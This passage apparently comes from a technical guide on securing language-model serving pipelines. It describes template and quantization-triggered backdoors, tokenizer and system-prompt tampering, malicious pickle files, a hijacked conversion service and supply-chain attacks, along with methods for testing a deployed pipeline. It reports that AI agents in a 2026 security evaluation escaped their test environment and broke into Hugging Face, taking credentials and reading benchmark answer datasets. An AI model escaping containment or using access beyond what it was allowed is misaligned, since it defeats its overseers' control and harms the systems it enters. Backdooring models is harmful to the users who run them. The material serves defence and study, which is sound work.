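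Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered files. The scanners check for malware signatures, unsafe loading code and vulnerable binaries, but the template is plain text with ordinary program logic. When Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download.

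The best check is to extract the template and compare it line by line with the one in the developer's original repository. The attack adds fewer than ten lines to a program that may have hundreds, which a reader could easily miss but a comparison shows immediately. Fogel and colleagues warn that running this check across a whole hosting site would raise too many false alarms, because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons. An operator with one pipeline can review each difference once, save the approved template and have the server load that copy instead of the one in the GGUF file. Comparing only the templates' outputs on test conversations is a much weaker check, because the outputs match unless a test happens to contain the trigger.

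Comparing outputs does catch accidental faults. Fogel and colleagues cite earlier work, ChatBug, in which models complied with requests they would otherwise refuse when the layout differed from the one used in training. Some templates also insert the current date, which has to be held constant before outputs are compared. Kaya (2026) held it constant for Llama in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*

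### The tokenizer

The tokenizer looks up each token's number in a table. The model learned what each number means during training, so a different table changes what it reads even though the weights stay the same. The server uses the same table to turn the model's output numbers back into text. If someone swapped the entries for "safe" and "unsafe", the user could see "safe" when the model had chosen "unsafe". This example follows from how tokenizers work, not from a reported attack. But a GGUF file stores the tokenizer's configuration beside the template, so anyone who can alter one can alter the other.

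Tokenizing is normally deterministic, so the check can be exact. The operator runs the same texts through the server's tokenizer and the developer's, and compares the token IDs. The texts should include several languages, program code, unusual spacing and imitations of the role markers, which the server should treat as ordinary text when a user types them. The operator should also compare the two vocabulary tables entry by entry to cover tokens that don't appear in the test texts. A badly mismatched tokenizer produces obvious nonsense, but a change to a few entries might never show up in normal use.

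### The system prompt

The system prompt is plain text, so anyone with access can change the service's behaviour in seconds. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. Grok began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa (The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025). xAI said the change was unauthorized and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (VentureBeat, *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*).

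xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but the change had bypassed it, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports. It was also the second such incident that year. In February, an employee's unapproved change had briefly made Grok censor sources that discussed Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

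After the May incident, xAI announced measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also set up a round-the-clock team to catch problems that its automated systems miss, and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. The measures against unreviewed changes address the cause, provided the server enforces them. Publication lets outsiders read the approved prompt but doesn't prove the service is using it.

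An operator should compare the approved prompt with the final text that reaches the model, because the template or other code may have added to it. The server can do this for every request by checking that everything before the user's first message matches the approved text exactly, apart from variable fields such as the date. This check would catch the hidden instruction in Fogel and colleagues' attack, which appears only when the trigger is present. Watching the model's behaviour is a less reliable way to find such changes. The Grok change was easy to notice because the chatbot kept returning to one subject, but a change that affected only rare questions could go unnoticed for months.

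### Ordinary quantization

Quantizing a base model can change how an adapter behaves, and quantizing a target model can change its behavior even without adapters. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 45 quantized versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten of these versions, a standard score for answer quality rose, or fell by no more than about two points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points. The 68-point drop was in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model whose quality score rose by 8.5 points.

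In the table, the number in each GGUF format's name is roughly its bits per weight. AWQ and GPTQ are 4-bit methods that use sample texts to decide how to round. The last column counts the versions that Kadadekar rejected after all the safety checks.

| Format | Versions tested | Quality held but refusals fell | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 |
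| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Quantization can strengthen or weaken refusal. Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. After 4-bit quantization, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become more cautious rather than better at recognising harm. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, quantization raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful answers from 18.0% to 24.2% according to a judge model, and by more according to human labels. The third model showed no significant change.

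To find out why, Kaya calculated the rounding error $E = Q(W) - W$ for each weight matrix and built models with weights $W + aE$. Setting $a = 1$ gives the quantized model, and $a = -1$ reverses every error. The estimated change in behaviour grew with $a$ and switched direction when $a$ was negative. Random errors of the same size had an average effect close to zero. The change therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors, which differs between models, methods and even programs that use the same number of bits.

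This may explain why the two studies disagree about GPTQ. Kadadekar's version of Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 points less often than the original, while Kaya's complied with jailbreaks about 5 points less often. The studies also used different prompts. Either way, an operator has to test the exact file the service will run rather than rely on the format's reputation.

The reference copy is the same model at full precision, with the same prompts, template and sampler settings. The operator should compare rates rather than individual answers. In Kaya's tests, even 8-bit quantization changed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. In the Llama jailbreak test, by contrast, 54 prompts changed from compliance to refusal at 4 bits and 13 changed the other way.

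An average over several models can hide large effects on individual models. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), the models refused an average of 18.6% of harmless requests before 4-bit quantization and 19.1% after. But the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in one small Qwen model and fell by 15.2 in another.

General measures of damage can also miss the problem. With half the normal rounding error, Kaya's Llama model assigned almost the same probabilities to ordinary text as the original, but its compliance with jailbreaks had already changed by 5.8 points. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports that 4-bit quantization left Qwen3-4B's score on a truthfulness test almost unchanged, while its compliance with requests to deceive rose from 42.7% to 53.7%.

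Someone should also read a sample of the answers. A smaller Qwen model in the same study appeared to comply with 77.6% of harmful requests at 4 bits, up from 56.7%. But 42% of its answers had become repetitive nonsense, so part of the increase may come from the judge counting broken answers as compliance.

### Models built to misbehave after quantization

Rounding also lets attackers hide harmful behavior. If a format stores weights in steps of 0.1, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different full-precision models therefore turn into the same quantized model. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that models that become identical after quantization can behave differently before it. An attacker can publish a full-precision model that passes every test and becomes harmful when the victim quantizes it.

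Egashira and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated a quantization-activated attack on large language models, using simple rounding methods. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to nine GGUF formats, where each weight's rounding depends on its neighbours. In the strongest case, quantization raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points. The attacker did not control the quantization, so an honest volunteer who converted the model would have activated the attack. QHijack-LoRA, an attack by Li and colleagues, needs only an adapter.

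The attacks have since become harder to spot. In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026), some attacked models at full precision resisted jailbreaks better than the originals, but after quantization the attack success rate reached 96%. Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, attacked agents that call software tools. When they served the same weight file at both precisions, the agent behaved normally at 16 bits but made the attacker's tool call in every test at 4 bits.

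Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, published the newest defence in November 2026. Their method gives the full-precision and quantized versions of each layer the same input $z$ and records how the outputs differ. Using 50 harmless prompts, it finds the main directions of these differences and restores the full-precision output along them:

$$f^{*}(z) = f_Q(z) + \big(f_F(z) - f_Q(z)\big)P$$

Here $f_F$ and $f_Q$ are the full-precision and quantized layers, and $P$ keeps only the chosen directions. The operator doesn't need to know what the attack does.

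The table compares the success rates of an older attack and a newer one. The first column covers jailbreaks against Llama-3.2-3B with the January 2026 attack. The second column gives the average over eight successful cases of an attack that inserts a few extreme weights, which cause other weights to round to zero.

| Version | Older attack | Extreme-weight attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 5.1% | 0% |
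| Quantized, no defence | 91.1% | 68.2% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 0% | 58.7% |
| QuantGuard, which adjusts the rounding | 0% | 69.4% |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 3.3% | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, all directions found | 1.1% | 0.3% |

With 32 directions, the correction adds about 3% to the model's memory use. Restoring all directions increased average memory use from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB, which loses much of the saving from quantization. The method needs the full-precision model and assumes that this model behaves well. Seo and colleagues have not tested it against an attacker who designs the weights so that the differences barely appear on harmless prompts. The correction has the same form as an adapter, so it belongs in the inventory and needs the same protection as an adapter.

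Operators who download a quantized file can check it by quantizing the developer's original weights and comparing the results. The common GGUF methods that Egashira and colleagues attacked use only the weights, so the same version of the tool with the same settings should produce the same numbers. AWQ and GPTQ also need the same sample texts. A mismatch means someone changed the file or used a different procedure. A match doesn't rule out an attack, because the attacker may have prepared the original weights. The main warning sign of such an attack is a sharp difference between safety results before and after quantization.

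### The sampler and the serving code

Answers can get worse even when every model file is correct. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude reported worse and less consistent answers, which Anthropic traced to three separate infrastructure faults. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that it had found the causes and deployed fixes by September 12.

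InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the faults were intermittent and that Claude ran on three hardware platforms. A test that reaches only healthy servers would miss such a fault. Suppose a service normally gives harmful answers to 0.05% of requests, but 5% of requests go to faulty servers where the rate is 2%. The overall rate is then about 0.15%, which exceeds a limit of 0.1%. Operators should therefore send the same test prompts to every type of server and compare the results.

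The sampler is easy to test separately. At temperature $T$, it raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.9 and "comply" 0.1, the service complies 4.2% of the time at a temperature of 0.7, 10% at 1.0 and 18.8% at 1.5. A fault that dropped the most probable token would make the service comply every time. As with the code that verifies draft tokens, the operator can supply these probabilities and count the results. At 0.7, 100,000 draws should give about 4,150 compliant choices, and a count more than 200 above or below that would almost certainly mean a fault.

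The operator can check the rest of the serving code against a simple, well-tested setup running the same weights. Both systems should receive the same token IDs, as in Kaya's comparison of two serving programs, so that template or tokenizer differences don't affect the result. Their next-token probabilities should then match except for small rounding differences. If large differences appear only on one type of hardware or only on long prompts, that pattern helps locate the fault.

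This comparison should use the server's real memory settings. While writing an answer, a server stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, and some operators quantize this cache to save memory. Quantizing the cache doesn't change the weight files, so checking them won't reveal it. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports tests on 320 harmful requests. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's overall refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, but it complied with 20% of the requests it had previously refused. With a 3-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B refused more often overall, yet complied with 12% of the requests it had previously refused. An operator who promises that the service will refuse particular requests therefore has to recheck each one after any change to the cache's precision.

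## Tracing where components come from

Many checks on a pipeline compare a file on the server with a reference copy, so they work only if that copy is correct. Before a component reaches the server, its author trains it on data from various sources and uploads it from an account on a hosting site. Other people find it by its repository name and may convert it to a different format. The operator's software then downloads and runs it. At each step, someone may be able to replace the component without breaking into the operator's own systems, and the inventory's last column should list that person too.

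### Training data

Anyone who can edit a dataset can change what a model learns from it, as poisoning experiments by Sanderson and colleagues showed. An operator who downloads the finished model has little chance of tracing such a change. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* points out that AI models often come with little information about their origin, training data or contributors.

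The operator of the example pipeline trained the product adapter and can therefore save the exact training set and record who edited it. No such record exists for the stranger's legal adapter, so the safety case for that adapter depends on tests of the finished weights.

### Accounts on the hub

Hugging Face lets programs upload files with an access token, which works like a password. Someone who steals a token with write access can replace a model's files without changing its name. Every pipeline that fetches the latest version then gets the replacement.

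*It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, June 2024) reported that Hugging Face had detected unauthorised access to Spaces, where users run and share AI applications. Hugging Face suspected the intruder had reached some of the secrets stored there. According to Techzine, the company revoked the tokens in those secrets and abolished tokens that belonged to whole organisations. It also improved its detection of leaked tokens and planned to replace the older read and write tokens with ones that have narrower permissions. Revoking a token stops further uploads but doesn't undo earlier ones, so an affected account holder would also have had to check the files.

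In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. They were active there until July 13, four and a half days after their first recorded action. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, did not identify which model the agents ran on. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed its models' involvement on July 21.

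The agents took several service credentials and read a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face detailed the intrusion in a longer report on July 27, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's summary of that report, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents reached five datasets with solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two sets of security challenges. Anyone who uses these challenges to measure a model's hacking ability now has to consider whether the model has seen the answers.

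For an operator, it matters more whether the agents could have altered stored models. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications. It also verified its published software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software). The agents did gain permission to write to some of the company's source code, but according to noze, a review found no unauthorised changes there. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* treats access, modification and publication separately because evidence about one doesn't settle the others.

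Permission to change source code does not include permission to change stored models, but someone who altered the hub's software might have been able to alter the files it delivered. Hugging Face itself found that nobody did so, and no outside investigator had confirmed that finding when noze wrote.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion when a language model that sorts its security alerts helped connect several of them. The company's security tools had produced warnings earlier, but staff had given them too low a priority. The company closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

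An operator who recorded each model's cryptographic hash before July 9 can check for alterations without relying on the company's review, by downloading the same version again and comparing the hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one.

### Repository names

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's name followed by the model's name, as in "AIOrg/Translator_v1". When an organisation deletes its account, its name becomes available to anyone. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in 2025 how an attacker could exploit this.

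If an organisation deletes its account without transferring its models, pipelines that fetch them stop working, which warns their operators. An organisation bought by another company may transfer its models to the new owner before deleting its account. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name, and the pipelines continue to work. But if a stranger registers the organisation's old name and uploads a model with the same title as the original, the redirect ends and the same code fetches the stranger's model. The pipelines keep running throughout, so their operators get no warning.

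Unit 42 tested this on two commercial platforms. Google's Vertex AI offered a list of Hugging Face models that Google had verified as deployable, but several came from accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of those account names and uploaded a model containing code that would give them remote access. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained control of the container running it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They then removed their code from both models.

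The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names, some in default settings that users might never look at. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed.

Unit 42's demonstration ran code, but an attacker could instead use an abandoned name to deliver altered weights. To prevent both, Unit 42 recommends requesting a specific commit, a recorded version of the repository with an identifier computed from its contents. An attacker who recreates the repository cannot recreate that commit with different files, so the download fails. For sensitive services, Unit 42 recommends scanning the model and then keeping a private copy.

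A name can also mislead by looking like another. In the 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration, the company Mithril Security edited an open 6-billion-parameter model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company uploaded the model under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the original developer. The edit barely changed the model's score on a standard benchmark. Recording a commit identifier would not protect an operator who confused the two names, because the identifier would refer to a version of the wrong repository.

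### File formats that run code

PyTorch, the most widely used software for building neural networks, traditionally saves models in a Python format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these can include arbitrary code that runs when someone loads the file.

In 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 models on the hub with harmful code of this kind. One opened a connection that would have given a remote party control of the computer. The connection went to an address on a South Korean research network, and a similar model carried a note telling people not to download it, so the makers may have been researchers. JFrog connected a decoy computer to one of the addresses, but no commands arrived before the connection closed a day later.

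JFrog also writes that most payloads labelled malicious were attempts by researchers and bug hunters to show that code could run, so the count of 100 models doesn't mean 100 attacks. In another JFrog count, cited by Trend Micro, 400 of more than a million models contained malicious code, or fewer than one in 2,500. A randomly chosen model is unlikely to contain such code, but operators don't choose at random, and an attacker can target files that a particular group of engineers is likely to use.

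Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files and labels suspicious ones as unsafe, but when JFrog wrote, users could still download them. On January 20, 2025, ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that the scanner had missed. Their pickle files were damaged partway through, and the scanner looked for dangerous functions only after confirming that a file was valid. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, so the harmful code at the start of the files ran before Python reached the damage. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and corrected the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the technique than an attack on real users.

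The scanner works from a list of known dangerous functions, so an attacker can look for one that isn't on the list. A safer approach is to use a format that has no place for code. Hugging Face developed safetensors for this purpose, and safetensors files hold only the weights and a description of how to arrange them. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) reviewed the safetensors library and found that the format left some details of the description undefined, so two programs could read the same file differently. If a scanner and a server use different programs, the scanner might approve something other than what the server loads.

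A component's file format can determine whether it is in the trusted base. If the draft model is a pickle file, its maker can include code that rewrites the verification routine, the template or the target model's weights when the server loads the file. Exact verification is then no longer enough to keep the draft model outside the trusted base. Code in a pickled reward model could also rewrite the selection code that limits the model's influence. Switching both files to safetensors removes the draft model from the trusted base and restores the limit on the reward model, provided that the server also does not run Python code stored beside the weights in the repository.

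The benefit is smaller for components that are already inside the trusted base. A safetensors file with a backdoor in its weights is safe to load, but the model loaded from it can still produce harmful answers.

### Conversion services

To help users move away from pickle, Hugging Face offered a service that converted a model to safetensors and proposed the new file to the repository's owner through an official bot. Anyone could request a conversion of any public model. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed in February 2024 that an attacker could take over this service.

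To convert a pickle file, the service first had to load it, and loading ran whatever code it contained. The researchers submitted a model that ran their code inside the service. They could have stolen the bot's access token and used it to propose changes to any repository under an official name. In a copy of the service that they built, they also found that their code stayed active after one user's request and could affect the next. An attacker could therefore have altered other people's models during conversion without the author or the repository owner seeing anything unusual.

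As a safeguard, the service compared the sizes of the old and new files and rejected any difference above 1%. However, the malicious model ran in the same program before this check, so the researchers could switch the check off. This design fails Anderson's first condition for a reference monitor, that it must be tamper-proof.

The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then. Google and Microsoft had both accepted changes from it, and the models with accepted changes among each company's ten most downloaded had a combined total of over 16 million downloads in a month. HiddenLayer did not take the token and found no sign that anyone had tampered with the Google model it used as an example. It informed Hugging Face before publishing so that the company could close or secure the service. Trail of Bits had identified part of the weakness almost a year earlier, when it listed arbitrary code execution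 in the conversion tool among its findings.

Conversion to safetensors is easier to check than quantization because it copies the weights without rounding. An operator can load the original on an isolated machine and check that every weight is identical in both versions.

### Downloads

An operator's software must select a source and version for each component it fetches, and popularity is a poor guide. On May 7, 2026, HiddenLayer found malicious code in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which was then among the most popular on the site, with over 200,000 downloads in a day. HiddenLayer's summary gives the year as 2025, apparently by mistake, since a Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) alert about the malware is dated May 9, 2026. The alert links the attackers' servers to a separate campaign on npm, a JavaScript package registry, that used names resembling those of genuine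 packages, but nobody had confirmed who was responsible.

Installation software can also pick the wrong source by itself. In December 2022, someone uploaded a package to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of Python software, with the same name as a component PyTorch needed, and the installer chose it over the genuine one. AVID's *Compromised PyTorch Dependency Chain* (2023) records that the problem affected the Linux version of PyTorch's daily pre-release from December 25 to 30. PyTorch then announced the incident and renamed the component to prevent further confusion.

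The false package collected files and information about the computer and sent them to an outside server. According to Wiz (2022), its creator claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data. The victims could not check either claim. They had requested the right package by its correct name, so reading their own code carefully would not have revealed the problem. Requiring a matching hash would have stopped the installation because the false package's contents differed from those of the real one.

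### Serving libraries

The code that passes requests and answers between users and models can change both, so it needs as much protection as the weights. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway to models from many providers. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two altered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. Malware in them searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys and sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes the attack and lists the safe versions.

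The first altered version appeared at 10:39 UTC. According to Integrity360, engineers at FutureSearch noticed the attack at 11:48 because a fault in the malware made it copy itself until their system crashed. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, which would mean they were gone before FutureSearch found the malware. But it also warns that anyone who installed or upgraded the library between 10:39 and 16:00 may be affected. For an operator checking old installation records, the longer period is safer.

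The LiteLLM team believes that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that the team used while building its releases. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces a wider campaign that started with Trivy on March 19, spread to npm and to another security tool, and reached a second Python package on March 27. A fault in Trivy could change the code on the servers of LiteLLM's users, even though Trivy never had to run there. The tools that build a serving library therefore belong in the trusted base along with the library.

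LiteLLM removed the altered versions, replaced its maintainers' credentials and hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate. It also compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the corresponding source code and found them clean. On March 30 it released a new version through a rebuilt process that separates the stages more strictly.

Users of LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because the image specifies the exact version of every package it needs. This practice, called pinning, also delays security fixes until someone changes the version. A compromise is to wait a week before adopting routine updates but install urgent fixes at once. A week's delay would have avoided both altered versions of LiteLLM. Waiting helps only if somebody else discovers the attack in the meantime, so it offers much less protection against a backdoor in a model's weights, which could stay hidden for years.

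### What the attackers changed

The table sorts the cases by effect. "Possible" means the access would have allowed the effect, but the published accounts don't report that it happened.

| Case | Type | Code execution | Stolen credentials or data | Changed model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch pre-release, 2022 | Incident | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Demonstration | No | No | Yes |
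| Conversion service, 2024 | Demonstration | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| Models found by JFrog, 2024 | Mostly researchers' tests | Yes | Possible | None reported |
| Spaces secrets, 2024 | Incident | None reported | Suspected | None reported |
| Models found by ReversingLabs, 2025 | Probably a trial | Yes | Possible | None reported |
| Abandoned names, 2025 | Demonstration | Yes | Possible | Possible |
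| LiteLLM, 2026 | Incident | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter, 2026 | Incident | Yes | Possible | None reported |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Incident | Yes | Yes | No evidence found |

None of the incidents outside research is known to have changed a model's alignment. The attackers ran programs or stole credentials and data. Only PoisonGPT, a research demonstration, changed what a model would say. The closest real case is the unauthorised editing of Grok's system prompt in 2025, but that change came from inside xAI. A supply-chain attack on alignment would more likely come from outside, in weights or a template.

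These cases are not a complete survey, and the lack of a known example is weak evidence that no such attack has occurred. Each attack in the table that investigators caught left a sign that ordinary security tools or engineers could notice, such as a dangerous function in a file, a suspicious connection or a crashed machine. Altered weights may leave no such sign. HiddenLayer points out that people can find a change to the weights only by using a program to compare the file with a trustworthy original. According to Trend Micro, code analysis and lists of software components are poorly suited to finding backdoors in models.

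The absence of reported attacks is weak evidence that none have happened. Suppose ten attackers had each altered the alignment of a public model, and each alteration had a 10% chance of being reported. The chance that none would be reported is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The 10% is illustrative, since nobody knows the real figure, but it would have to be much higher before the absence of reports meant much. With a 50% chance, all ten would go unreported only about once in 1,000 times.

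Attackers may also have had little reason to try. Stolen cloud credentials are useful immediately, while making a model more likely to answer harmful questions benefits the attacker only if the right people use it. This would explain the pattern in the table equally well, and the published evidence doesn't show which explanation matters more.

After a credential theft, LiteLLM advised affected users to replace all their secrets, search for a file the malware left behind and check which versions they had installed. Those steps deal with the theft, but in many services the same credentials would also let an attacker replace an adapter, a template or a steering vector. Even after an ordinary credential theft, an operator with an alignment guarantee should therefore also compare every file the stolen credentials could reach with a copy saved before the theft, and repeat the safety tests if any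 differ.

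## Testing the assembled pipeline and confirming that it is the one running

Checks on separate components can't establish a guarantee about the whole service. The operator has to test the assembled pipeline, then make sure users' requests reach the pipeline that passed.

### How many prompts the test needs

The test should use the same interface that ordinary users use, with all the production settings. For the example pipeline, this means both adapters at their approved strengths, the formatting vector, the served number format, drafting switched on, 16 candidates per answer, the reward model and the guard. The operator should save every answer, including the 15 candidates that the reward model rejected, along with the settings and the hash of each file.

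Suppose the service answers a randomly chosen prompt harmfully with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no harmful answers in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ or more at 95% confidence, this chance has to be 5% or less:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If $n$ tests produce no failures, they support an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. To claim a rate of at most 0.1%, the operator therefore needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the number to about 4,700, and allowing three raises it to about 7,800, provided the operator sets the allowance before testing.

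A service has to be much better than its limit to pass reliably. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it gets through 3,000 prompts without a failure only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, it passes 74% of the time. Allowing up to three failures in 7,800 prompts raises the pass rate for the 0.05% service from 22% to about 45%.

The bound also holds only if the prompts are a random sample from the set named in the guarantee. Ten rewordings of each of 300 prompts do not make 3,000 independent tests. If the service fails and engineers repair it using the failed prompts, they need new prompts for the next test. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful answers, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

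### Attackers, triggers and rare answers

A test of 3,000 prompts that finds no failures puts an upper bound on the average failure rate for similar prompts, but it is weak evidence of how the pipeline will handle prompts chosen by an attacker. It is even weaker evidence that the pipeline has no backdoor. If a trigger phrase occurs in one prompt in a million, the sample has a 0.3% chance of containing it, and whoever planted the backdoor will have picked a phrase that test sets lack.

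An attacker can also repeat the same request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each request, they collected one answer at temperature zero, then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1.0. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

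| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column depends heavily on the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself make 63% of requests appear to fail. The low figure for Olmo suggests that this judge makes fewer such errors, at least on Olmo's answers, but someone should read the flagged answers before relying on numbers like these.

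Taking 10,000 answers to every prompt is too expensive for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard way to estimate rare events. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers often, then correct for how much more likely the copy was to write each one. With $k$ answers $x_i$ to a prompt $c$, the estimate is

$$\hat{Q}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\,h(x_i, c),$$

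where $p$ is the original model's probability, $q$ is the altered copy's, and $h$ is 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the original gives one particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the copy gives it with probability 0.2. In 500 samples from the copy, the answer appears about 100 times. Each appearance is weighted by $0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005$, so the estimate is $100 \times 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001$, which matches the original's probability. In 500 samples from the original, the answer would probably not appear.

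Angell and colleagues make the copy by steering the model away from refusal, using the direction that Arditi and colleagues described. The copy must stay close to the original, or a few samples with huge weights will dominate the estimate. So they either blend the two models' probabilities or let the copy write only the first tokens and the original finish the answer. An automatic search on a tenth of the prompts picks the settings. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

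The estimates also depended heavily on wording. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it an attack. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A low estimate for one phrasing therefore may not hold for another.

Estimates for many prompts are more useful. If a share $F(\tau)$ of prompts have a harm probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of their reworded requests and used it to predict how bad the worst cases would be among the other 70%, which worked well. The prediction holds only for prompts of the same kind, so it doesn't cover new kinds that an attacker invents.

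In the example pipeline, the probabilities in the formula have to come from the served model, with its adapters, formatting vector and rounding. The operator can set $h$ to 1 only for harmful answers that the guard would let through. The result is a rate per candidate, and choosing among 16 candidates can raise it up to sixteenfold. The method needs the model's weights. Angell and colleagues tested it on single-turn requests to models that don't write out their reasoning. It can also underestimate the rate if the altered copy rarely produces the kind of harm that the original does. It is useful for finding weak spots, but the 95% bound still has to come from the plain test.

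### Showing that a change made no difference

A small test can easily miss a real difference, so an engineer who repeats one after an update and finds no significant difference can't conclude that the update was harmless. In an equivalence test, such as the one Kadadekar used for draft models, the operator first sets a margin for the change in the failure rate. The update passes only if the whole confidence interval for that change lies within the margin.

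Both versions should answer the same $n$ prompts. Let $b$ be the number of answers that went from safe to harmful and $c$ the number that went the other way. If the changes are few compared with $n$, the usual 90% interval is roughly

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

If 30 of 1,000 jailbreak prompts change for the worse after the update and 24 change for the better, the interval for the net worsening runs from −0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The update therefore passes with a margin of three points but fails with a margin of one.

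For a strict guarantee, this method takes more prompts than repeating the original test. If one answer in 1,000 changes its label, equally often in each direction, narrowing the interval to 0.05 percentage points either side of zero takes about 10,800 prompts, compared with 3,000 for repeating the original test against the 0.1% limit.

If an update should leave the calculation unchanged, as with new serving software or a different graphics chip, the operator can compare the calculations instead. Exact comparison fails because of rounding differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different outputs. The paper's method tolerates such variation.

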